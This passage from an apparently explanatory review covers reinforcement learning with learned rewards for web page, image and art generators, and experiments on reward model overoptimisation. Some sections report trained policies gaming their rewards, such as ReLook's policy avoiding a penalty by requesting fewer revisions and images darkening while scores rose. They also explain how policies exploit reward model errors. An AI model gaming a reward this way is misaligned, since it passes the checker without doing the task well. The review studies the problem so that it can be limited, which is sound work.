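On summarisation, the two step counts are almost the same, and GPT-5's judgements barely favoured either policy at that point. This supports the suspicion that GOPO follows much the same path as GRPO and is faster mainly because it takes bigger steps.

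The length of training also favoured GOPO. For the larger models, Choi and colleagues stopped GOPO training when the policy reached a fixed limit on drift. They stopped GRPO at the same step, when it had drifted only about as far as GOPO had halfway through training.

GPT-5 also compared the two methods at the same training step. The 8B GOPO policy's win rate, averaged over all checkpoints and sampling temperatures, was 57% on summarising and 53% on chat. With the 4B model on summarising, GOPO's win rate averaged 56% over the first 40% of training and 50% over the last 30%, suggesting that its early advantage had faded. The 8B model kept its lead until the end of training.

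One test, IFEval, used a program rather than a reward model or a judge to check whether responses obeyed instructions such as a ban on commas. The best checkpoints from both methods scored between 77.9% and 78.5%, a difference of three or four prompts out of 571.

Ranks are calculated the same way for web pages, but the benefit may differ. It depends on how reliable the gaps between a reward model's scores are, and a model that scores screenshots could be more or less reliable in this respect than one that scores summaries. A higher reward also shows only that the policy's outputs get higher scores from the reward model. If that model overrates large photographs, a method that raises the reward twice as fast will probably also add large photographs to the pages twice as fast.

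### Win rates against scores in images

Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with images. They used GRPO to train FLUX.1-dev, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step, on 5,000 prompts using several rewards. They added randomness to the noise removal so that one prompt and one starting noise pattern gave eight different images.

In the baseline runs, a model such as HPSv2 (the predecessor of HPSv3) or UnifiedReward scored each image separately. In Pref-GRPO, a different model, UnifiedReward-Think, compared all 28 pairs of images in each group, and each image's win rate became its reward.

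A third kind of run kept the UnifiedReward scorer but used only the order of its scores. An image with the third-highest of eight scores beat five of the other seven and earned a reward of 5/7, however close the scores were.

| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.77 | 59.31 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
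| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from direct comparisons | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

UniGenBench (Wang et al.) and GenEval both test whether an image contains what the prompt describes. The aesthetic score comes from a model that none of the runs used as a reward.

Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward's scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, but it changed both the form of the reward and the model supplying it. Converting the same scores into win rates gained only 0.70 points, about an eighth of that improvement. On GenEval, the conversion accounted for about a quarter of the improvement. Most of the improvement on both benchmarks therefore came from replacing the scorer with a model that compares images directly.

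The 0.70-point gain is still useful evidence about order and size. GRPO standardises both scores and win rates, so their advantages have the same average square, and this comparison avoids the larger steps that complicate the GOPO result. Order alone did slightly better than order and size together, but Wang and colleagues give no margin of error, and a gain this small could be chance.

They put more weight on stability. Training on UnifiedReward's scores gradually made the images unnaturally dark while the reward kept rising, and training on HPSv2's scores made them badly oversaturated. Judging by their sample images, converting UnifiedReward's scores into win rates removed much of the darkening.

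Their explanation, that GRPO inflates tiny gaps between scores, doesn't quite fit this result, because win rates computed from the same scores inflate tiny gaps too. A better explanation may be that ranks limit the influence of outliers. In a group of eight, an image with an unusually high score can get an advantage of up to 2.65, but the image with the top win rate never gets more than 1.53. If very dark images sometimes got very high scores, ranks would have reduced their influence.

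Ranks also magnify the effect of a scorer's mistake when two completions are nearly equal. *GRRM* (2026), which trains translation models, seems to overstate the problem when it argues that any two completions in the wrong order will mislead the policy under GRPO. If a scorer swaps bakery pages B and D, both still get positive advantages, and the update still moves the policy away from A and C. But with ranks, the swap moves 0.77 of advantage from B to D, while exchanging the reward model's scores of 1.9 and 1.6 would move only 0.18.

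Random errors in the comparisons did limited harm to Pref-GRPO. When Wang and colleagues reversed 10% of the comparisons at random, the model's UniGenBench score fell from 69.46 to 67.92, still well above any run trained on scores. The test didn't measure the effect of a consistent bias. Direct comparison also takes longer than scoring. With groups of eight, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3, and with groups of 16 it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

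Researchers working on text have started to separate the form of the reward from its source in the same way. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) compares a baseline that uses win rates over all pairs with runs in which a judge scores each answer alone. *MatrixReward* (2026) compares GRPO, GOPO and a method based on pairwise ranks, using the same policy and number of completions for each. A project on web pages could copy either design.

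### A web page generator, stage by stage

Xiao and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison on web pages. They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, on AesCode-358K, a set of about 158,000 plots and 200,000 web pages written as code. They then trained both models with GRPO, generating eight pages for each prompt, and called the resulting models AesCoder.

The GRPO reward combined the paper's three agents. The GPT-5 judge of screenshots carried 80% of the weight, while the HTML checker and the web agent, which tries up to three interactions, carried 10% each.

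They tested every version on OpenDesign, their own benchmark of 840 web design prompts. In the table, "look" is GPT-5's score out of 100 for the screenshot, and "use" is the average number of interactions that worked.

| Training | 4B look | 4B use | 7B look | 7B use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.3 | 0.67 | 46.3 | 0.38 |
| SFT | 78.1 | 0.62 | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| SFT, then rejection sampling | 79.3 | 0.71 | 79.9 | 0.75 |
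| SFT, then DPO | 78.5 | 0.70 | 80.0 | 0.71 |
| SFT, then GRPO with a judge that reads the code | 79.0 | 0.71 | 78.2 | 0.72 |
| SFT, then GRPO with the three agents | 81.9 | 1.04 | 81.2 | 0.94 |

SFT brought two very different models to almost the same score for look. It accounted for 32 of the 35 points the 7B model gained over all of training, and about five of the nearly nine points gained by the 4B model, which started much higher. SFT also raised the 7B model's score for use from 0.38 to 0.70, but the 4B model's pages became slightly less responsive.

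GRPO with the three agents then raised the appearance score by about three or four points, and clearly more of the interactions worked. GRPO with a judge that only read the code added less than a point for the 4B model and nothing for the 7B model. This suggests the judge has to see the rendered page. But the experiment removed the screenshot, the HTML checker and the web agent together, so it can't show how much each contributes.

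Rejection sampling and DPO scored in between. They used the same prompts and number of training examples as GRPO, but all their pages came from the SFT policy before the update began, while GRPO kept sampling from the policy as it improved. GRPO's lead may therefore come as much from these newer pages as from how it uses rewards.

#### The judge behind the benchmark

The agents that score pages on OpenDesign also supplied the reward in training. The prompts are different, so the policy can't have memorised its answers, but over 20,000 training prompts it has learned what GPT-5 rewards in a screenshot. A rise in its OpenDesign score therefore shows that training optimised the reward, but not that people would like the pages more. The test also favoured the full reward over the version whose judge only read the code, because that version never trained on screenshot scores.

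Xiao and colleagues support the benchmark with two comparisons to human judgments. First, OpenDesign's ranking of ten well-known models nearly matched the ranking from public votes on Design Arena, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Second, a GPT judge and ten professors and graduate students compared 200 pairs of pages. The judge agreed with people 80.9% of the time, compared with 68.7% agreement among the people themselves.

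The second figure implies that no judge can match an individual rater more than about 81% of the time, which would make the GPT judge practically perfect. It's more likely that ties were counted differently in the two percentages, or that the 80.9% measures agreement with a majority vote. The GPT judge also saw two pages side by side in this test, whereas it scores one page at a time in training and on OpenDesign.

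Another problem is that the pages in both comparisons came from models that Xiao and colleagues hadn't trained against the judge. GPT-5 may rank those pages fairly and still overrate pages from a policy trained for a week to maximize its scores. To rule this out, people would have to compare pages generated before and after GRPO.

The people in the study did compare the finished AesCoder with other models, on 100 prompts. They preferred it to GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, both much larger models, more than 55% of the time, and to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 about half the time. This is good evidence that the whole recipe works. But the SFT version might also have beaten GLM-4-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B, which scored only 69.4 and 73.7 for look on OpenDesign, well below the 78.1 that the 4B model had reached after SFT.

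### A critic that looks at the page

*ReLook* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used separate judges for training and testing. The policy wrote a page, a browser took three screenshots over about two seconds, and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored them. The policy could also get written advice from this model and revise the page, for up to three rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the results on ArtifactsBench, a benchmark of visual and interactive coding tasks.

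Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 3,000 tasks, with no SFT stage, and the parts of the method were added one at a time. Scores are out of 100 and cover 300 randomly chosen ArtifactsBench tasks.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 21.59 |
| Critic's score as the reward | 24.89 |
| Plus zero reward for pages that fail to render | 25.84 |
| Plus keeping only revisions that raise the score | 27.88 |

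The critic's score made the largest difference. The rendering rule matters because only about 40% of the policy's pages rendered properly at the start of training, and about 80% did at the end.

Li and colleagues first tried a penalty for revisions that made a page worse, but the policy learned to avoid it by requesting fewer revisions. They replaced the penalty with the last rule, which discards any revision that doesn't beat the best score so far and allows up to ten tries for a better one.

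The trained policy scored 27.88 with the critic available during the test and 25.44 without it. The lower score is only 0.55 more than that of the version trained on the critic's score alone. Most of the benefit of the revision rounds therefore came from using the critic during the test, not from what the policy had learned. Using the critic also increased the time per request from 18 to 123 seconds.

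The gains were smaller with a second starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Training with the critic's score as the reward raised the model's score from 21.04 to 21.67, and the full method raised it to 23.08. A good-looking design also didn't guarantee working code. On HTML tasks that a program checks, the Qwen model's score fell from 65.0% to 63.3% when the critic's score was the only reward, but rose to 67.5% with the full method.

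Using Gemini for the test makes it less likely that the policy merely learned one model's quirks, but Gemini and the critic may share some preferences. Li and colleagues justify relying on both models by citing ArtifactsBench's finding that they agree with human experts more than 90% of the time. As with OpenDesign, that figure doesn't cover pages from a policy trained to score well with one of them.

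In a small blind test, five annotators ran code from ReLook and from the untrained model on 100 tasks. The majority preferred ReLook on 50 tasks and the untrained model on 20, and found no difference on 30. A split this uneven is very unlikely to be chance. Because ReLook had no SFT stage, the improvement comes from reinforcement learning and the revision rounds, though the test can't separate their effects.

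### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

The AesCoder scores suggest that SFT brings a policy roughly to the level of its examples. GPT-5 and the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder wrote the web pages in AesCode-358K. On OpenDesign, GPT-5 scores 81.0 for appearance and Qwen3-Coder 79.9, and both AesCoder models scored about 78 after SFT on those pages. GRPO then raised them slightly above both GPT-5 and Qwen3-Coder, which imitation alone would be unlikely to do. However, these scores are GPT-5's ratings of screenshots, so the AesCoder models' lead may not hold under a different judge.

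ReLook shows that a policy can improve without SFT, but more than half of its pages failed to render properly early in training. When all eight pages in a group fail, each gets a reward of zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues didn't try starting with SFT, which would probably have fixed many of the broken pages with less compute than 40 steps on 64 GPUs at 80 minutes a step.

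The SFT stage may not need to be large. *AesCode* (2026), a separate project despite its name, uses only 3,000 demonstrations before reinforcement learning on 7,408 prompts. Xiao and colleagues used over 100 times as many examples, but did not test whether a tenth of the data would have worked as well.

These comparisons also don't give SFT equal training time. On the same eight-GPU machine, Xiao and colleagues spent about two days on SFT for the 7B model and about seven on GRPO. They didn't try another seven days of SFT with more or better pages. Rejection sampling comes closest to that test because it continues SFT on the policy's own best pages. It achieved about a third of GRPO's improvement in how pages looked for the 4B model and about half for the 7B model.

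### What human judges would have to compare

The four projects include two tests in which people judged trained policies. ReLook's test compared a trained policy with an untrained one, and AesCoder's compared a finished model with other companies' models. Neither test compared two reward signals, or the same policy before and after GRPO. The Apple contest used blind human judging to compare reward models, but the judges were the researchers themselves.

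AesCoder's human results allow a rough estimate of GRPO's effect on human preference, which could be small. The 4B model led Qwen3-Coder-30B by 8.3 points for appearance and GLM-4-32B by 12.5, and people preferred it a little more than 55% of the time. If preference above 50% grows in proportion to the score lead, the 3.8 points that GRPO added would raise it to only about 52% or 53%. This estimate could be too low because it ignores the extra working buttons, which people would notice if they used the pages.

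Researchers would need about 2,200 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a 53% preference. At the Apple designers' pace of almost five a minute, this would take between seven and eight hours, which is short compared with a week of GRPO on eight GPUs. Raters would need longer to click through each page, but they could also check whether the buttons work for people, not just for the agent that supplied the reward.

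## Reports from pipelines that have been built

A developer who trains a design generator for a product or an artwork usually runs the training pipeline a few times and changes several things between runs. A report on such a project can show that the pipeline runs, what it costs and where it fails, but rarely which change caused an improvement, because nobody trained a matching version without that change.

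### CoSprite's game previews

CoSprite makes preview pictures for games by having a language model write JavaScript that draws a still image on a canvas. Cumulus, a company that supplies GPU computing, built the training pipeline and published its own account of the work. The starting model, MiniMax-M2.5, could draw good previews but also produced blank canvases and clipped layouts. CoSprite had no labelled examples, and Cumulus ruled out manual annotation, so models judged the previews.

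For each prompt, Cumulus sampled several previews, rendered them in a browser window of fixed size and dropped the visibly broken ones. A model judge compared the rest in pairs, as in a tournament. Cumulus fine-tuned the generator on good previews from this process, then trained it with GRPO, using a judge to rank each new group. Higher-ranked previews earned larger rewards, and broken ones lost points. Long code also lost points because shorter code costs less to generate.

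Cumulus tested the results on 50 new prompts, with Gemini scoring each preview out of 25.

| Model | Previews that rendered | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88% | 19.27 |
| After SFT | 94% | 20.85 |
| After GRPO | 92% | 19.59 |

Cumulus writes that SFT raised the mean score by 2.64 points, but its table shows a gain of 1.58, and it doesn't explain the difference. Even the smaller gain may have little to do with better design. Successful previews rose from 88% to 94%, which is from 44 to 47 of the 50 prompts. If a failed preview scored zero, which Cumulus doesn't specify, the three extra previews would account for about 1.3 of the 1.58 points, and a difference of three previews could easily be due to chance.

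Cumulus also reports that the SFT model did better than the original on 64% of the prompts (32 of 50). It calls the gains statistically significant but doesn't name the test. If the SFT model did worse on the other 18 prompts, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in 15.

GRPO did worse than SFT on both measures. Cumulus describes it as a second stage after SFT. If the run started from the SFT model, it lost four fifths of SFT's gain in score, and if it started from the original model, it gained almost nothing. The length penalty may be partly to blame, since the policy could earn reward by shortening its code even if the picture got somewhat worse. Cumulus gives no code lengths, so we can't check whether the previews at least took less code. It presents the run as proof that the loop can train stably, which is fair, and it put the SFT model into production.

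### A watercolour painter

Narreddi (2026), in *Training AI to Paint with Code*, had a more personal aim. Surya Narreddi is a designer in Brooklyn, and he and his collaborators trained the open model Qwen 3.5 35B to paint flowers in a style he liked. The training loop has four steps:

1. The policy receives a prompt such as "draw a peach hibiscus in watercolour" and writes a program that uses p5.brush, a JavaScript library that imitates paint.
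2. A browser runs the program and saves the picture.
3. A model judge compares the picture with two reference paintings, drawn at random from a pool that Narreddi rated by hand.
4. The result becomes part of the reward, and GRPO updates the policy.

His first reward added up nine signals and didn't use the pool. Five of the signals were scores from model judges for how well the picture matched the prompt, how recognisable it was, and its aesthetics, technique and depth. These five made up 48% of the weight, but they correlated with one another at 0.85 to 0.95, so they all measured roughly the same thing. Code length made up another 32%, and by step 30 it no longer distinguished one painting from another. The reward levelled off at about 0.65, and every painting was the same flat flower with five rounded petals.

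The second reward gave 60% of its weight to the comparison with the pool, 30% to HPSv3, and 5% each to working code and code length. The judge's only criterion was which picture was the better hibiscus watercolour. With two references, a painting can win only none, half or all of its comparisons, so the score is coarse. But when Narreddi had earlier asked the judge for scores from zero to ten, almost all of them were near zero.

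Narreddi reports that the next run reached the old plateau three times faster and kept climbing, while its programs shrank from 13,500 tokens to under 2,000. The shorter programs are a real change in the output, but the faster climb is harder to interpret because a score of 0.65 under one reward doesn't mean the same as 0.65 under another. The new reward also removed redundant judges, tripled the weight of HPSv3 and changed the length rule, so we can't tell from this run how much the pairwise comparisons contributed.

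### What the reference pool contributes

To build the pool, Narreddi rated 1,664 generated images as "love", "okay" or "nope". He kept 581 of them, including 117 rated "love", and the judge's references came from those 117. This takes far less work than ranking every group, and one person can do it before training starts. A studio could train for a different style by replacing the pool and keeping the same code.

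It's less clear how much of the person's taste reaches the policy. The person only chose the references. The judge decides whether a new painting beats them, and its own preferences in watercolour affect that decision, although Hugging Face, whose reproduction of the project uses the same method, says of the judge that "its only standard is the pool".

Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that one new painting scores 1 on the judge's scale and another scores 0. Against a reference that scores 0, the first painting wins 73% of the time and the second wins 50%. Against a reference that scores 2, the first wins 27% of the time and the second wins 12%. Both win less often against a stronger pool, but the first stays ahead. So if the judge has one consistent scale, changing the pool changes the strength of the signal but not which painting the policy learns to prefer.

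The person's taste can still influence the training in other ways. The judge may favour paintings that resemble the references in style, though neither project tested this. In the reproduction, the author also stated a preference directly by instructing the judge to look for bleeding colours, translucent washes and soft edges. A good test would be to train the same model twice, with pools chosen by two people of opposite tastes, and see whether they could tell the results apart.

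The pool also leaves out most of what the person disliked. Narreddi's "nope" ratings removed images from the pool, but he didn't give the judge those images as examples of what to avoid. He planned to train a small reward model on all his ratings, including the rejections, but the project didn't reach that stage.

### The open reproduction

Hugging Face published its reproduction in September 2026, along with the code, the reference pool and every painting from the main runs. To build the pool, four open models painted hibiscus flowers from photographs and revised the paintings over three rounds of written criticism from a vision model. The author alone then rated every result and kept 178, sorted into "love" and "okay". Because models made all the paintings, the author's taste could only select among things that models already produce.

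The judge compared each new painting with four references, two from each tier, in both presentation orders. The author included the "okay" tier so that a weak early policy would sometimes win. A win against either tier earned the same reward.

Three runs divided the reward differently between the judge and HPSv3. The HuggingEnvs model cards for *watercolour-grpo-judge-led*, *watercolour-grpo-hps-led* and *watercolour-grpo-hps-only* break down the rewards. Each pair of figures gives the averages over the first and last thirds of a run.

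| Run | Judge weight | HPSv3 weight | Steps | Total reward | Comparisons won | HPSv3 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge-led | 0.60 | 0.30 | 110 | 0.45 to 0.72 | 36% to 70% | 0.56 to 0.77 |
| HPS-led | 0.30 | 0.60 | 110 | 0.57 to 0.82 | 43% to 83% | 0.63 to 0.82 |
| HPS-only | 0 | 0.90 | 60 | 0.58 to 0.71 | – | 0.57 to 0.71 |

The judge-led run gained more total reward than the HPS-led run, 0.27 against 0.24, because of how the two totals are weighted. In both runs, the share of comparisons won rose more than the HPSv3 term, and the judge-led total gives that share twice the weight that the HPS-led total does. By the end, the HPS-led run was winning more comparisons against the pool.

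A larger weight on the judge didn't produce more wins. This may be because a weak early painting loses nearly every comparison, which gives the policy little to learn from, while HPSv3 still scores a poor flower higher than a very poor one. The judge-led run stayed almost flat for its first 30 steps. But each mix was run only once, so the difference could also be luck.

#### What the runs learned first

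All three policies first learned to avoid bad paintings, such as nearly blank canvases and shapeless washes. Between the first and last third of each run, the number of paintings with a total reward below 0.3 fell from 99 to 16 in the judge-led run, from 37 to 4 in the HPS-led run, and from 33 to 11 in the shorter HPS-only run. In the HPS-only run, the median painting of each step improved by 0.155 and the best by only 0.034. Hugging Face attributes three quarters of that run's gain to bad paintings becoming rare, and the HuggingEnvs model card gives an even higher share.

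Improvement in the good paintings also added 0.12 and 0.16 to the average reward in the two runs with the judge, compared with 0.03 in the HPS-only run. The share of the canvas covered in paint at least doubled in both runs with the judge. The author's explanation is that a policy can keep improving while it still has references to beat. But the HPS-only run may have ended before better paintings became the main way to earn more reward. It stopped at step 60, and by the estimate in its model card, bad paintings would have run out only near step 94. Comparing only the first 60 steps of each run would be fairer, and the published paintings would allow it.

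The paintings within each run became alike. The author attributes this to the pool, which shows only one kind of flower. The training prompt was also always "a peach hibiscus", so there was no penalty for painting the same successful flower every time. By the end, the judge-led run looked the most varied and interesting to the author, while most HPS-only paintings had settled on the same colours. But the author built the pool and knew which run was which, and no independent rater compared the runs.

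The policies also used only seven to nine painted shapes on average, although the prompt specified 15 to 30. The number of shapes had almost no relation to the reward, so training did not encourage the policies to follow this instruction.

#### Faults that looked like bad taste

Before these runs, the author tried three changes to the reward, including a different pool and no judge at all. None of them made the reward rise. The fault turned out to be in the training settings. Four changes then got a run to learn:

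- The author raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005.
- The new schedule kept it constant after a short warm-up instead of lowering it throughout the run.
- Training updated small added weights in all 40 layers of the model, where it had reached only ten before.
- GRPO stopped dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation.

The author made the changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. But without them, it would have been easy to mistake a flat curve for evidence that a model can't learn taste from a pool.

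The last change matters because one failed painting, like a broken bakery page, shrinks the gaps between the other advantages in its group. Suppose seven paintings score 0.60, 0.62 and so on up to 0.72. With the division, the advantages of the best and worst differ by 2.78. If an eighth painting scores zero, the difference between those same two paintings falls to 0.51.

When a render timed out or a scorer didn't respond, the software gave the painting a reward of zero, even though the policy hadn't caused the failure. This affected about 1.5% of paintings overall and 5.2% in the worst run. If failures were random, a 5.2% rate would put at least one false zero in about a third of groups of eight. The author fixed this by leaving such paintings out of the group.

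Leaving them out may introduce a smaller bias. One render took between 69 and 96 seconds, and the deadline was 90. If the most elaborate paintings are the slowest to render, the policy would seldom receive a reward for them.

Because of another fault, the test after training measured the original model instead of the HPS-only model, whose added weights failed to load with only a warning. The results matched those from before training, and the author withheld them. Nobody has tested the judge's consistency, for example by giving it the same painting twice.

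The 60-step run took about 18 hours on one H200, a high-end GPU, and the 110-step runs took 32 to 35 hours. HPSv3 needed a second large GPU throughout. Rendering took 70% to 80% of each step, so a faster renderer would save more time than a faster policy.

### An earlier attempt with one rater

Long before these projects, the writer Gwern tried to train a generator on his own taste. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes his experiment, from late 2019 and early 2020, with a version of GPT-2 that wrote folk tunes as text. He listened to about ten seconds of each of two tunes and chose the better one. He trained a reward model and a policy over about 23 rounds, adding ratings of the policy's new tunes as he went. This took roughly 7,400 comparisons and more than 40 hours of listening.

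The policy kept collapsing into tunes that repeated the same few notes, which the reward model failed to penalise. A stronger KL penalty made the collapse more abrupt but didn't prevent it. Gwern then stopped a run before he expected it to collapse and compared its tunes blind with the original model's. He preferred the new tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons (44%, although he reports 46%). This shows no improvement, and the shortfall from half could be chance.

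Gwern mainly blames a lack of ratings, since some of OpenAI's text tasks needed up to 60,000. He also suspects that the reward model learned too little from his pairs, because the two tunes had nothing in common. OpenAI compared texts with the same beginning, which makes it easier to tell what a rater is responding to. Designers' revisions in the Apple study have a similar advantage, because both pages in a pair share most of their content.

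His automatic ratings may also have done harm. A script marked broken or repetitive tunes as losers, and these ratings made up about 70% of the final data. The reward model may therefore have learned mostly about faulty notation rather than music. He also found a rule in OpenAI's code that scored any text without an early full stop as -1. Tunes in this notation rarely contain full stops, so almost every tune got the same score until he removed the rule.

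Gwern had to use his ratings to teach a small network what good music sounds like. The watercolour projects started with judges that had already learned a lot about pictures, so a few hundred or a few thousand ratings were enough to produce a working reward. But this means more of the final judgement comes from the judge's earlier training and less from the person.

### Who ranks the groups

No published design pipeline seems to have people rank every GRPO group. For CoSprite and both watercolour painters, a model made the comparisons during training, and any human judgement came from material collected beforehand.

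A small run has few enough groups for a person to rank. The judge-led watercolour run had only 110, but they appeared about 19 minutes apart, so someone would have had to be available for 35 hours. A run with one person ranking every group would still be useful, because it would show how much is lost by using a model judge instead.

### What companies report

Companies also use designers' judgements in training, but they describe the practice without publishing measurements. In Fast Company's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste*, Figma's AI research lead, Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam, says that general-purpose models often can't judge design quality reliably. Her team therefore collects examples that Figma's designers consider "great" or "good" and uses them to train models further. The two grades resemble the tiers of the watercolour pool. The article doesn't say whether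 they supply examples for SFT or pairs for a reward model.

Figma has also advertised for an "AI Model Designer" to connect its researchers with its designers and oversee the quality of evaluations. Someone in that job could influence training by deciding what the evaluations measure, even without ranking any pages.

Nick Heiner, head of reinforcement-learning environments at Surge, which supplies human feedback to AI laboratories, described a similar influence to Fast Company. He said the results reflect the taste of the people who manage the raters as well as the raters' own. Managers write the instructions, choose the experts and decide whose answers count for more. A reward model trained on the answers will also learn the effects of these decisions.

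The head of Contra, a hiring platform for creative workers, puts the rate for this kind of expert work at about $50 to $250 an hour. In Choi and colleagues' summarisation run, replacing the reward model with human rankers would have taken 427 hours, which would cost about $21,000 to $107,000 at those rates.

Taste Labs, a start-up, sells designers' judgements to AI laboratories. In *Ending AI Slop*, its founder, Castello Branco (2026), says the company works with over a thousand experts. She recommends using programs to check whatever they can verify, such as whether a page uses a brand's colours and typefaces, and people to judge style. When two reviewers disagree about alignment, one has probably made a mistake, but when they disagree about style, she would keep both answers and record who gave each, so that training can serve different tastes instead of averaging them. Her proposal fits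 the evidence that designers explain their choices in consistent ways, but she reports no training results.

She also recommends linking each criticism to the part of the code that produced the fault. The Apple team did something similar with designers' sketches, which were its most successful form of feedback.

Marcelo Afonseca, a founding member of Taste Labs, told the Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) that the company had raised $18.5 million and worked with the main AI laboratories, which he didn't name. He expects that subjective work will always need human judges. The company has a commercial interest in that prediction, and in Castello Branco's claim that human judgement is still far ahead of any model judge. She acknowledges that the laboratories often don't tell Taste Labs how its data affected their models.

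## Experiments on optimising a learned reward for too long

Gwern's music generator collapsed into a few repeated notes, and his reward model didn't penalise them. Other researchers have since caused similar failures on purpose. They train past the point where training helps and measure how far the learned score diverges from real quality.

### How errors become the target

Developers fit a reward model to rankings of pages that an earlier policy wrote. Suppose these are bakery pages whose photographs fill between a tenth and a third of the screen, and designers usually prefer the larger photographs. The reward model learns that larger photographs are better, which is correct within that range.

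GRPO then makes high-scoring pages more likely, so the photographs grow. Eventually most pages open with a photograph that fills the screen and pushes the order button out of sight. Designers never ranked a page like that, so the reward model's training data contains no evidence against it. The reward model continues to score larger photographs higher and gives these pages its highest scores yet, which moves the policy further towards them.

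Underrating does less harm than overrating. If the reward model underrates illustrated pages, the policy writes fewer of them, but training pushes the policy toward whatever the model overrates. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes GARDO, a method based on the same observation that reward hacking often occurs where the reward model is most uncertain. Held-out accuracy is a poor way to detect these errors because the held-out pairs usually come from the same earlier policy as the training pairs.

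Selecting on a score also exaggerates quality when the errors are purely random. Suppose a page's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow normal distributions. A page that scores $s$ above average is then better than average by only

$$s \cdot \frac{\text{Var(quality)}}{\text{Var(quality)} + \text{Var(error)}}.$$

If the reward model orders 73% of pairs correctly, the fraction of a page's score advantage that reflects real quality is 0.44, so a page that scores 3 points above average is really about 1.3 points better. But if the errors are random, quality still rises with the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out that random error therefore can't explain why quality eventually falls. They attribute the fall mainly to the policy moving outside the range of the reward model's training data.

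### A reward model in place of people

Tracking human judgement throughout many training runs would take an enormous number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its score as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of text responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

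They measured how far the policy had moved as $d$, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-N selection, the KL divergence is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, so choosing the best of four gives $d = 0.80$ and choosing the best of 1,000 gives $d = 2.43$. For reinforcement learning they used PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty.

The proxy score kept climbing with both methods, while the true score rose and then fell. These two formulas fitted the gain in true score:

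$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

In each formula, $\alpha$ describes how useful the proxy is at the start and $\beta$ describes how quickly optimisation reduces that usefulness; both values differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, and it held when they tested it up to $N = 60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable for very short runs because its slope becomes infinite at $d = 0$.

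### Where the curves peak

At the peak, the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-N selection the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

For reinforcement learning the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*.$$

With invented values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.15$ for best-of-N selection, the true score peaks at a distance of 2, with a gain of 0.6. This corresponds to choosing the best of about 147 pages. Choosing the best of four already gives a gain of 0.38, nearly two thirds of the maximum. The gain falls back to zero at a distance of 4, which would take about 24 million samples per prompt to reach. A developer who picks the best of a few dozen pages is therefore unlikely to do much damage with a proxy of this quality.

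Reinforcement learning can over-optimise the reward much more easily. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the gain peaks at 0.90 at a distance of 4.48. It falls to zero at a distance of 12.2, and nothing prevents a long run from getting that far.

Substituting $d = c\,d^*$ into the formula for reinforcement learning shows that, at $c$ times the ideal distance, the policy keeps a fraction $c(1 - \log c)$ of the best possible gain. It keeps 85% at half the ideal distance and 61% at twice the ideal distance. Without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in these runs grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so distance grew roughly in proportion to steps. The same percentages therefore apply roughly to training time, and a developer who can't tell where the peak is is better off stopping early than late.

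The same numbers also measure how far the policy has moved from the reward model's training data. A distance of 4.48 is a KL divergence of about 20, so a completion from the new policy is typically $e^{20}$, or roughly 500 million, times as likely under that policy as under the old one. If the ratio were the same for all of them, the old policy would write such a completion once in 500 million attempts, and 90,000 comparisons would almost certainly contain none. Some of this movement may be harmless, because the divergence includes harmless changes, such as a renamed variable, as well as harmful ones, such as a photograph that covers the order button.

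With a better reward model, the peak comes at a greater distance. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, while $\alpha$ barely changed in reinforcement learning. In the example above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.20 to 0.15 would more than double the ideal distance, to 10.3, and raise the best gain from 0.90 to 1.55.

Training on four times as many comparisons also helped substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. Models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The 1,063 rankings in the Apple study fall below this threshold, but the comparison is loose because Apple's reward models started from a network that already scored interfaces.

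A larger policy started from a higher true score and had less to gain, but its score peaked at almost the same KL distance from the starting policy as a smaller policy's did. The optimisation method mattered more than policy size. Reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-N selection for a similar improvement, so developers can infer little about a safe KL limit for one method from the limit for the other.

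These experiments measure disagreement between two text reward models from the same family. The models may share mistakes that people would notice, in which case the true score would fall sooner than the gold score. The gold model also gives the same output the same score every time, whereas designers can disagree with one another.

### Later work on the curves

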